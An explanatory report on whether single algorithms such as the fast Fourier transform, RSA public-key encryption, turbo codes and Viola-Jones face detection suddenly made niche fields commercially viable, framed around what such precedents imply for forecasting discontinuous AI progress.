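# Single algorithmic advances that made niche fields commercially viable

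## What counts as a sudden move from niche to market

An algorithm is a procedure a computer can follow to solve a given kind of problem, such as sorting a list or finding the faces in a photograph. Most algorithms improve through many small changes by many people, but occasionally one new method seems to do far more. It arrives in a niche field, with few researchers, little money and no sizeable market, and some years later companies are selling products that depend on it. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, is an early example. It splits a signal into its component frequencies with much less arithmetic than earlier methods. Later candidates include public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and programs that predict protein shapes.

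Such cases matter especially to people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), because many of their forecasts extend past trends. Those trends are a poor guide if one idea can suddenly make a niche field commercially viable.

### Why AI forecasters ask

The trends mostly concern neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a slightly altered version of the total. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system.

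A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most use the Transformer, a design published in 2017 that can relate each word in a passage directly to the others and calculates for each passage which of them matter. During training, it processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could use far more compute for training. They compare the resulting systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

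Forecasters extrapolate trends in both the inputs to AI and its scores. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates the best models' capability scores to October 2028, but warns that the method doesn't account for what drives the trend. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also criticize the whole approach in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, because it "assumes continuity" and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

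A missed breakthrough could matter a good deal. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, connects large jumps with one party gaining a decisive advantage and with a single, high-stakes moment of deployment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can.) *takes on takeoff*, a post on AI safety, adds that safety techniques developed before a jump may stop working after it, and that there may be little or no time between the first serious warning and catastrophe.

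One argument holds that if intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find the key to it in one or a few steps, and that if it is also valuable, each step would bring a huge gain. AI Impacts found this argument weak because large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things, but forecasters have disputed the matter since 2008. The closest thing to direct evidence is past cases in which a single algorithm seems to have created an industry, if they really happened that way.

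### Four tests for a claimed case

The claim that an algorithm took a field from niche to market contains four separate claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The field was a niche when the method appeared.
2. The advance was a single method.
3. The gain was sudden.
4. A market followed because of it.

The opposite of a niche is a crowded field, where many well-funded groups compete to improve the same thing. Sudden jumps are easier to achieve where nobody has been trying. AI Impacts gives the example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, whose number might rise sharply if one rich person took an interest, though this would reveal little about technology. AI is at the other extreme. Sarma and colleagues put investment in AI infrastructure by companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. A precedent from a niche therefore applies to AI only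 if there is some further reason to think that crowding makes no difference. Whether a field was a niche should also be judged by its state before the new method appeared, because success attracts researchers and money, and an almost empty field can look crowded within a few years.

Establishing that the advance was a single method is often harder. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a study of how computing research reaches the market, attributes the revival of neural networks to a combination of new algorithms, new sources of training data, and large gains in computing power and memory. In such cases, it helps to estimate how well the previous best method would have done with the new data and machines. If it would have done nearly as well, the new algorithm deserves little of the credit. A famous system may also combine a dozen ideas, some of them decades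 old, under one name.

For the market claim, a method is commercially viable when customers pay enough for a use of it to cover the cost of that use. Technical success can come well before that. Sarma and colleagues point out that law, regulation or strategy may confine a very capable system to the organisation that built it. The causal part of the fourth claim ("because") is the hardest to establish, and it depends on how one measures a jump.

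### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a departure from a past trend, measured in the years of progress at the previous rate that arrived at once. The measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that the project went on updating until 2020. The calculation is short:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

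In the project's example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the previous rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Many technical measures grow by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, so their progress can be counted in doublings. If a measure doubles every two years, an eightfold jump is three doublings, or six years of progress at once. If two years had passed since the previous record, the trend would have produced one of those doublings anyway, so the discontinuity would be four years. Because expected progress is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a jump equal to a century of expected progress counts as no discontinuity. AI Impacts (2019) accepts this odd-looking consequence in its notes on method.

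AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals ten to 100 years of progress, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a jump robust when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly falls outside it. It found ten jumps that were both large and robust in 38 trends, which it had picked because they looked likely to contain jumps.

The size of a discontinuity, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the curve fitted to that progress. If a measure stood at 100, 200, 400 and 800 at two-year intervals and then leapt to 6,400, the leap equals six years of progress on a steady doubling trend, but 48 years on a straight line from the first point to the last, which rises about 117 units a year. Benchmark scores can also understate progress because they have a ceiling. For example, a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the number of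 errors.

The measure is also very demanding in fields that already move fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. At that rate, a method that immediately cut the cost tenfold would be a discontinuity of eleven months. A ten-year discontinuity would require a cut of roughly 140 billion-fold. Counting only ten-year jumps will therefore miss most of what people in AI would call a breakthrough, so for recent cases it is worth reporting the raw factor as well as the figure in years.

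Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, are a good test of the formula. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the best score had been rising by about 6 points a year. The record had been 130.0 since June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.1 years. Subtracting the quarter of a year that had passed since the last record leaves a discontinuity of about ten months. Given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score, it could be anywhere from three months to a little over a year.

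The larger effect was on the rate of progress. After September 2024 the frontier rose by 14 points a year. Over two years, that adds 16 points more than the old pace would have, far more than the initial jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and identified reasoning models as the driver. A new method can therefore have a large effect over time even if it causes barely any jump when it first appears.

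The jump from zero sales when a new product launches has to be excluded, because every new product makes it and it counts as infinitely many years of progress under the formula. AI Impacts sets such beginnings aside as common and uninteresting, and argues that an important novelty should also show up in some broader measure that people were already improving. For an algorithm that opens a market, that measure could be the cost of doing the job by any method.

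### When a market opens and nothing jumped

Sales can start abruptly even when the technology improves steadily. Suppose a service costs 100 to provide, the cost falls by 30% a year, and customers will pay up to 10. The cost at the end of each year is 70, 49, 34, 24, 17, 12 and 8, so there are no sales for six years, and they begin in the seventh. This is a threshold crossing, a sudden change in usefulness that occurs when steady improvement passes a required level. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that gradually get better until someone can reach the next island.

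If a new method halves the cost at the end of the third year, the discontinuity is 1.9 years, because that is how long a halving takes at 30% a year. The market therefore opens 1.9 years earlier, in the fifth year. On a logarithmic scale, the method accounts for only about three-tenths of the tenfold fall in cost that the market required. Ordinary progress accounts for the rest, although anyone looking back would be tempted to say that the method created the industry.

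Whenever a cost falls by a steady percentage each year, a one-off drop equal to several years of that decline brings the market forward by the same number of years, provided it comes before the cost reaches the threshold. Each case therefore depends on how long customers would otherwise have waited. For a forecaster's purposes, a method created the market if it saved them thirty years, but only brought it forward if it saved them two.

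Falling prices alone can make an AI service commercially viable quickly, without a sudden advance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three to a thousand each year, depending on the benchmark and the level. A service that costs ten times what customers will pay would become saleable in about two years at the slowest rate and four months at the fastest. However, these estimates are based on benchmarks, which Roodman and Bye caution are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

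One economic argument is that thresholds should seldom produce a windfall. AI Impacts imagines that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Makers would then spend heavily to reach that speed early, up to the point where the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. The project offers this as theory, with partial support from nuclear weapons, which sharply increased explosive power per unit of weight without clearly becoming a cheaper way to destroy things. The argument also depends on makers seeing the threshold coming and having the money to chase it. These conditions fit crowded fields better than niches, which may be why abrupt openings seem more plausible in niches.

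### Four dates

A claim about cause needs a chronology, most of which comes from four dates: when the inventors published the method, when it first outperformed the existing method, when someone first paid to use it, and when it became widely used. The adoption lag is the time from publication to wide paid use. The National Academies similarly distinguish research, first commercial deployment and eventual business breakthrough, and found that the path from early insight to successful product is unpredictable and sometimes takes decades. This report divides their research phase at the point where the new method first outperforms the old one, because it may start out worse and need years of work to overtake it.

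The gaps point to different obstacles. A long wait between publication and the first win suggests that the idea was incomplete, or that it needed data or machines that did not yet exist. If the win came early and the customers late, the obstacle was more likely price, regulation or lack of demand. If customers were paying for the method before it beat the incumbent, they presumably wanted something the comparison didn't measure, such as convenience.

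Each of these dates is less firm than it looks. Engineers in industry developed virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one computer. Academics reinvented the idea in the 1990s to let one microprocessor run several software environments, and in that form, according to the National Academies, it became a foundation of cloud computing. The adoption lag is a generation longer if it is counted from the 1960s rather than the 1990s. A method may first beat its rivals on a benchmark years before it does so in daily operation. Wide use has no natural cut-off, so a date for it needs a stated measure, such as a share of new products or inclusion in an industry standard. Use can even come years before publication if a company or government agency keeps a method secret.

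## 1965 to 1995: the fast Fourier transform and public-key encryption

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) made an existing calculation much faster, while public-key encryption did something no published method could do. Scientists and engineers adopted the FFT within about two years, but public-key encryption took almost twenty years to reach a mass market.

### How the FFT saves work

A Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of regular waves. A digital recording of a chord, for example, is a long list of air-pressure readings, and its transform gives the strength of each pitch in the chord. The transform turns N readings into N numbers, one for each frequency. To find the number for one frequency directly, a computer multiplies every reading by the matching point on a wave of that frequency and adds up the products. Doing this for all N frequencies takes about N² steps.

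In April 1965 James Cooley, a mathematician at IBM, and the statistician John Tukey published a way to get the same answer in about N log N steps, where log N is the number of halvings that bring N down to one. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Split the readings into two lists, the even-numbered and the odd-numbered ones.
2. Find the transform of each half-length list.
3. Combine them. Multiply a result from the odd list by a fixed factor, then add it to the matching result from the even list to get one number of the full transform, and subtract it to get another.
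4. Carry out step 2 by the same trick, splitting the lists again and again until each holds a single reading, which needs no work.

Each level of combining takes about N steps, and there are log₂ N levels. Eight readings require three levels, so they take about 24 steps instead of 64. A million readings require about 20 levels and about 2 × 10⁷ steps instead of 10¹². On a machine that does a million steps a second, that is about 20 seconds instead of nearly twelve days.

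*The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (Cooley, 1987) put the speed-up at about 100 for a modest record of about 1,000 readings. In an early analysis, the average error fell by the same factor as the number of steps. The FFT also sped up filtering, such as removing hum from a recording. A filter replaces each reading with a weighted sum of many others, which again takes about N² steps if the filter is as long as the record. After a Fourier transform, filtering needs only one multiplication per frequency.

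These factors somewhat overstate the practical gain, because few people used the direct method in full. Analysts already used the symmetry of the waves to cut the work by a constant factor. Those who only wanted to know how a signal's power was spread across frequencies could use a method of Tukey's from the 1950s, which gave good estimates without any large transform. The work fell most for people who needed every frequency of a long record, and many of them had not attempted the calculation before.

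### Why earlier discoveries had little effect

Carl Friedrich Gauss had the essentials of the fast Fourier transform around 1805, in a Latin text published in his collected works in 1866. A German textbook of 1924 included the doubling trick but gave it little prominence. G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published it again in 1942, with timings for hand calculation: 10 minutes for 8 frequencies, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64.

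Those timings explain much of the neglect. If the work had grown with the square of the number of frequencies, 64 would have taken 640 minutes, so the trick made the calculation between four and five times faster. That was useful, but the trick would have made it 50,000 times faster for a million frequencies, which nobody was going to calculate by hand. Danielson and Lanczos remarked that one could apply the halving "twice or three times". They also valued it as a check on accuracy, since their desk calculations contained many mistakes.

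Even after computers arrived, the idea spread slowly. In 1948, L. H. Thomas used a related method, which he had worked out from a library book, to do a large Fourier calculation on punched-card machines, but he did not publish the method until 1963. Philip Rudnick, at an oceanographic institute in San Diego, programmed the 1942 version for his own data and told nobody until he saw Cooley and Tukey's paper. Lloyd Welch at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory derived an FFT by algebra at almost the same time and described it only in internal reports.

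So many people found the method independently that, without Cooley and Tukey's paper, someone else would probably have made it widely known within a few years. The paper may therefore have brought the FFT into wide use only a few years sooner, despite the large gain in speed.

Cooley and Tukey's version of the fast Fourier transform spread largely because of Richard Garwin, a physicist at an IBM laboratory. Garwin learned of it from Tukey at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers and realised that it could help to detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records, and submarines from sound. He asked Cooley to write a program, saying he needed it for a problem about helium crystals. Cooley didn't see why it was important and put his own research first until Garwin began telephoning him, and sometimes his manager.

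A patent attorney who attended IBM's mathematics seminars then asked whether the idea was new. After learning of precedents, IBM decided to put the algorithm in the public domain and publish quickly. It also took out full-page advertisements in *Scientific American*. IBM sold computers, so a free algorithm that gave customers more to compute was presumably good business.

### The growth of digital signal processing

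The FFT arrived just as new analog-to-digital converters were giving engineers much more data to process. The converters could turn a varying voltage into several hundred thousand readings a second. At 200,000 a second, a million readings take five seconds to collect. Engineers had previously processed signals mostly with physical circuits, which limited them to the operations a circuit could perform.

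Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already developed digital methods for speech, music and images, but according to Cooley, the great obstacle was the amount of computing required. One of the researchers, Tom Stockham, used the FFT to restore old Enrico Caruso records and later founded Soundstream, a digital recording company. In 1967 about a hundred people, including heart surgeons, geologists and oceanographers, met at a country house in New York State to work on uses of the algorithm. Janine Connes brought infrared measurements of the planets in records of 512,000 readings, too long for the fast memory of any existing machine. The participants worked out how to use slower storage as well, and the planetary spectra she produced became a standard reference.

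The market is harder to date. Because the algorithm was free, customers paid for the machines that ran it. *The Story of the Fast Fourier Transform* names Nicolet and its subsidiary Federal Scientific among the firms that exploited it, and credits Federal Scientific with analysing the 18-minute gap in Richard Nixon's White House tapes, so commercial FFT equipment existed by the mid-1970s. By 1987 Cooley was explaining the transform to scientists who relied on "black boxes" to compute it. ETHW's *James W. Cooley*, an engineering-history page, lists communications, consumer electronics, radar, medical diagnosis and seismology among the fields that now depend on digital signal processing.

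A tribute to Cooley in the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2019) says the time was right for the algorithm because computers were improving rapidly. A rough calculation helps separate the algorithm's effect from that of cheaper computers. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a hundredfold saving from the algorithm would equal about 13 years of hardware improvement, and a 50,000-fold saving about 31 years. These are large jumps by the standards of most technologies. But an instrument maker who had records of 1,000 readings and needed costs to fall by a factor of 10,000 would have got a factor of about 100 from the algorithm and would have had to wait for hardware to supply the remaining factor of 100.

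### The key-distribution problem

In conventional encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they must share it before they can exchange a message. Armies could send keys by courier, but for businesses this was slow and expensive, and strangers could not exchange private messages without first arranging a key. The system also scaled badly, because giving every pair in a group of n people its own key takes n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for 1,000 people.

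Whitfield Diffie had the idea of separating the key that encrypts from the key that decrypts in the spring of 1975. In 1976 he and Martin Hellman published it, together with a way for two strangers to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose they publicly settle on the numbers 13 and 2:

1. Alice secretly picks 4. She works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 13 and sends the remainder, 3.
2. Bob secretly picks 5. He works out 2⁵ = 32, divides by 13 and sends the remainder, 6.
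3. Alice raises Bob's 6 to her secret power: 6⁴ = 1,296, which leaves a remainder of 9.
4. Bob raises Alice's 3 to his: 3⁵ = 243, which also leaves 9.

Both now hold the number 9, which they never sent. An eavesdropper who saw the 3 and the 6 would have to work out one of the secret powers from them. This is quick with numbers this small, but no publicly known method is practical on ordinary computers when the numbers are well chosen and hundreds of digits long. Alice and Bob can use their shared number as the key to a fast conventional cipher.

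### RSA with a two-digit key

Diffie and Hellman had described what a public-key cipher should do without giving a complete one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one in 1977, and it took their initials. RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product appears to be very hard. (A prime has no divisors except itself and one.) A toy key shows all the steps:

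1. Choose two primes, 3 and 11, and multiply them to get n = 33.
2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Choose a public exponent that shares no factor with 20, such as 3. Then find a private exponent whose product with it is one more than a multiple of 20. Here that is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21.
4. Publish 33 and 3. Keep 7 secret, along with the two primes.

To send the message 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and transmit the remainder, 31. The owner of the key calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. This works because raising a number to the power 3 and then 7 is the same as raising it to the power 21. The remainders on division by 33 repeat every 20 powers, so the 21st power has the same remainder as the first.

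An eavesdropper knows n (33), the public exponent (3) and the encrypted message (31), and could find the private exponent (7) by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. A real n can have more than 900 digits. The owner can also apply the private exponent first to create a digital signature, which only they could have made but anyone can check with the public exponent. This lets a customer's computer verify a bank's identity as well as keep the conversation private.

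GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, developed public-key cryptography in secret before anyone published it. James Ellis conceived of the idea there in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks invented a special case of RSA in 1973, according to the declassified account summarised by McCurley (1998) in *Merkle, Diffie, Hellman*. The public learned of this only in the late 1990s. Ellis explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that scientists normally gain by publishing first, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible.

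Secrecy explains why no market followed, but not why the armed forces themselves were slow to use the idea. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that the first military device to use public keys, the STU-III, did not exist until the 1980s. A lack of cheap hardware may have delayed military use too.

### RSA's long wait for customers

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded RSA Data Security in 1982, and the company obtained an exclusive licence to MIT's patent. The company nearly failed. RSA's calculations were too slow on most computers of the time, according to the company history *RSA Security Inc*. Jim Bidzos, who took over in 1986, described the company as having no products, no customers and no revenue, according to ICANNWiki.

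A small firm called Iris Associates rescued RSA. It was writing Lotus Notes, a program that let office workers share messages and documents over a network, and Lotus took a licence in 1987. The same year, RSA announced BSAFE, a toolkit that let other software companies add encryption to their own products. In lecture slides on the company's history, Bidzos wrote that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation became a customer in 1988 and the networking firm Novell in 1989. Another history, *RSA Data Security*, gives 1989 for Digital. About 100 companies were using the toolkit by 1993.

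Web commerce then made public-key encryption a mass-market technology. By the mid-1990s, American Banker's *If It Has to Do With Data Security* listed RSA in the Netscape Navigator browser, two electronic payment systems and home banking. In 1995 RSA spun off VeriSign, which issued the digital certificates that vouch for a website's public key, and in July 1996 Security Dynamics bought RSA. In 2000, the year the patent expired, the combined company had revenues of $280 million, though part of this came from devices for identifying users, according to Institutional Investor's *Arthur Coviello Jr of RSA Security*.

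RSA took about 18 years to go from invention to wide use, or 25 years counting from Ellis's work. Several overlapping obstacles delayed it, including slow computers early on and government resistance. The journalist Garfinkel credited cheap microprocessors with making the arithmetic practical. Bidzos's slides for 1990 quote a press report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was objecting to the choice of RSA's technology.

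The timing of sales suggests that demand was the main constraint in the later years. In 1977, few paying customers had the problem that the algorithm solved. The early licensees mostly sold networked products, and the industry grew fastest when the web gave millions of people a reason to send card numbers to companies they had never dealt with. Online shops needed the algorithm because they couldn't give every visitor a key in advance, as a bank can with its own branches.

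### The two cases against the four tests

Both fields were niches only in a limited sense. Digital signal processing was small in 1965 because it cost so much, but Fourier analysis was an old and widely used subject, and the defence establishment was keenly interested. In cryptography, almost nobody worked in the open, while classified research was well funded and, in Britain, several years ahead. When a magazine reprinted his 1978 article *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* in 2002, Hellman recalled that most of his colleagues had called him crazy for entering an area where the NSA had spent lavishly for decades. Commercial demand was also emerging by 1978, when the original article described recent business interest as "almost explosive" and attributed it to the computerisation of information.

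The FFT comes closest to being a single method. Public-key encryption needed Diffie and Hellman's idea and then a working cipher, and selling it to the public also required certificates and browsers. The FFT gave a very large gain as soon as a program existed. It is harder to judge how suddenly public-key encryption improved on earlier practice, because the real alternative was a courier and no one seems to have tracked the cost of introducing two strangers securely. It clearly offered a new capability, but for years most computers were too slow to use it.

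The dates look like this:

| | Fast Fourier transform | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1965 (Gauss's version, 1866) | 1976, with RSA in 1977 |
| First advantage over the existing method | 1965, in IBM's first programs | 1977 on paper; mid-1980s on ordinary computers |
| First paid use | Mid-1970s at the latest | 1986 or 1987, for RSA |
| Wide paid use | Between the mid-1970s and 1987 | About 1995 |
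| Adoption lag | Roughly 10 to 22 years | About 18 years |

The case for causation is stronger for public-key encryption than for the FFT. Without public-key encryption or an equivalent, it is hard to see how web commerce between strangers could have worked on the scale it did. Digital signal processing would probably have grown without the FFT as computers became cheaper, though later and with shorter records. Neither market appeared suddenly. The FFT changed what researchers could do almost at once, but products took longer, and RSA had hardly any buyers in its first decade.

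### How a new algorithm can threaten a market

RSA is commercially valuable only as long as nobody can factor large numbers fast enough to break it, and no one has proved that this is impossible. Other public-key systems rest on similar assumptions, so the market depends on a few mathematical problems staying hard to solve. Diffie observed in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that all the systems that then seemed practical and secure were closely related, and that the search for different ones had met with little success.

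On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which specify replacement methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether RSA is among them, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

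The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier. The White House cyber office (ONCD), the signals intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, however, the NSA alone told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, and spoke of a "significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. The notices may have been meant for different readers, since the NSA's advice was for networks whose secrets have to last for decades.

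In its guidance, the NSA also told those operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency allowed larger versions of established algorithms, including RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The US standards body, NIST, published a brief statement without technical details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised the secrecy for leaving security specialists and policymakers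 to work from "breadcrumbs".

The immediate effect on the encryption business is that customers spend sooner. They still need private connections, so they switch methods when one proves weak, and eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster switch. Data already sent is in greater danger. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, and a new cipher cannot protect copies already taken.

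Replacing an algorithm can also take almost as long as adopting one. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. A US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

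## 1993 to 2026: error-correcting codes, face detection and logic solvers

Turbo codes for noisy radio links, fast face detection and modern logic solvers all took less time to reach a wide market than public-key encryption did. Phones, cameras and computer chips were already selling in large numbers, so companies could add the new methods to existing products. This sped up adoption, but it weakens the claim that the algorithms created the markets. In October 2026, AI systems found a later advance in logic solving that overturned a famous hypothesis but has had no practical use so far.

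### The Shannon limit

A noisy radio link flips some of the bits it carries. An error-correcting code adds check bits, calculated from the message, that allow the receiver to find and repair the damage. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved that every noisy link has a maximum rate at which such codes can work. For ordinary radio noise, the limit is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A link with a bandwidth of one million hertz and a signal as strong as the noise can carry up to one million bits a second. Tripling the signal power doubles that.

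Shannon also showed that below the limit, a random code with long enough blocks will almost certainly make errors as rare as desired. But a random code has no pattern to help with decoding, so the receiver would have to compare the signal with every possible message, and a 1,000-bit block has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. For 45 years engineers used codes with enough structure to decode. These codes fell short of the limit, so engineers compensated with stronger transmitters or slower links.

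They measured the difference in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is a factor of two and 10 dB a factor of ten. The usual test is how much signal energy each message bit needs, relative to the noise, to keep errors to about one bit in 100,000. Without a code, each bit needs about 9.6 dB. A typical single code of the early 1990s needed about 4 dB, and the two-layer code on the Voyager space probes about 2.5 dB. The Shannon limit is about 0.2 dB for a code that sends two bits for each message bit using simple two-level signals.

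In 1993, Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, three engineers in Brittany, introduced the turbo code in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*. It needed a signal-to-noise ratio per bit of only 0.7 dB, about 0.5 dB above the Shannon limit, while the best earlier practical codes were more than 2 dB above it. A transmitter could use a third less power than the Voyager code required, or less than half the power required by the typical single code.

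Those factors are much smaller than the FFT's speed-up of 100 or more, but turbo codes achieved 1.8 dB of the roughly 2.3 dB left to gain. Coding had improved by about 7 dB in the 45 years since Shannon's proof, so at that average rate 1.8 dB equals roughly 11 years of progress. This figure does not subtract the time since the previous record.

### Two decoders that share their evidence

A turbo code combines two simple encoders:

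1. Send the message bits unchanged.
2. Run them through the first encoder, which produces a stream of check bits. Each check bit depends on the current message bit and the ones before it.
3. Shuffle the message bits into a fixed order that the receiver also knows, and run them through the second encoder to get another stream of check bits.
4. Drop every other check bit from each stream, so that the link carries two bits for each bit of the message.

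The shuffling matters because each simple code can miss patterns of errors that barely change its check bits. Shuffling usually rearranges such a pattern into one that the second code can detect. Shuffling over long blocks also gives the whole code some of the randomness that Shannon's proof relied on, while each half remains easy to decode.

The receiver has one decoder for each encoder. Each decoder calculates odds for a bit and passes them to the other, instead of deciding at once whether the bit is 0 or 1. Suppose the received signal alone gives odds of 2 to 1 that a certain bit is a 1, and the first decoder's check bits favour a 1 by a further 3 to 1. The first decoder passes on the 3, and the second multiplies it by the 2 to get odds of 6 to 1. If the second decoder's own check bits favour a 1 by another 5 to 1, the odds rise to 30 to 1.

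The second decoder returns only the 5, because if it returned all 30, the first would count its own evidence twice and its odds would quickly become too extreme. The first decoder recalculates the odds for all the bits with this new evidence, and the exchange continues until the odds settle. The inventors shuffled 65,536 bits at a time and ran 18 rounds. Turbo codes are named after the turbocharger, which feeds energy from an engine's exhaust back into the engine to boost its power.

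### From disbelief to mobile phones

According to IEEE's *Turbo Codes*, many experts did not believe the result at first because it far exceeded what they thought possible. The original paper also left out details that others needed to reproduce it. The doubts lasted about two years, until Divsalar and Pollara, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, confirmed the performance in *Turbo Codes for PCS Applications* (1995). Their paper gave a complete design that could suit personal communications services, a new generation of digital mobile phones.

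The inventors expected customers from the start, and the first page of the 1993 paper lists French, European and American patents. The standards for third-generation (3G) phones adopted turbo codes around 1999, and the first commercial 3G network opened in Japan in 2001. Fourth-generation phones also used turbo codes. By the tenth anniversary of the invention, there was enough activity to fill a book, *Turbo Code Applications*, whose thirteen technical chapters each cover a different communication technology.

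Error-correction coding was hardly a niche field in 1993. It had its own conferences, decades of theory, and customers in space agencies, satellite companies and modem makers. Turbo codes did not create the market for mobile phones either, since millions of people already owned digital ones that used older codes. But turbo codes needed less power per bit, which let operators serve more data with their fixed amount of radio spectrum.

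### Why Gallager's codes waited thirty years

In his doctoral work at MIT, finished in 1960, Robert Gallager had devised codes that could come about as close to the limit. He published the work as a paper in 1962 and a book in 1963. Engineers now call these low-density parity-check codes. Each code consists of many small checks, and each check requires a few bits to have an even sum. In one typical design, every check covers six bits and every bit belongs to three checks, however long the block is.

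Because each check involves so few bits, a decoder can process the checks one at a time. It uses each check to estimate how likely each bit in that check is to be a 1, combines the estimates for each bit, and repeats. This is the same kind of exchange as in a turbo decoder, with thousands of small checks in place of two encoders.

Gallager's codes were neglected mainly because computers weren't powerful enough. The codes work best with blocks of thousands of bits or more, but Gallager could only simulate blocks of a few hundred, and a decoder built from 1960s electronics would have been far too expensive. Engineers turned to codes that their hardware could handle, and most theorists preferred codes with neat algebraic guarantees. By the time computers were powerful enough, few people remembered the idea.

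David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes in the mid-1990s and found that they rivalled turbo codes. In 2001 other researchers designed a version whose theoretical limit lay within 0.0045 dB of Shannon's. Satellite television adopted Gallager's codes a few years later, and 5G phones use them for data in place of turbo codes. By then his patents had long expired, which appealed to manufacturers who would otherwise have had to license turbo codes.

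Turbo codes deserve less credit in light of this history. With 1990s computers, someone would probably have tried long versions of Gallager's codes within a few years anyway. The number of years is hard to estimate, because the success of turbo codes was one reason people looked again at passing probabilities back and forth.

### Face detection in real time

Finding a face in a picture means checking every position and size at which a face could appear. Even a small picture has hundreds of thousands of regions to check, and almost none contain a face. By the late 1990s, several programs could find faces accurately, but too slowly for live video.

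Paul Viola and Michael Jones described a much faster detector in a technical report of February 2001, *Robust Real-time Object Detection*. The detector looks for differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles, such as the strip containing the eyes, which is usually darker than the cheeks just below it. It measures each difference by adding up the brightness of the pixels in each rectangle and subtracting one total from the other.

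The integral image makes those sums almost free. It is a table the same size as the picture, in which each entry is the total of all the pixels above and to the left, including the pixel itself. Here is a picture of nine pixels next to its integral image:

| Picture | Integral image |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 12, 21 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 12, 27, 45 |

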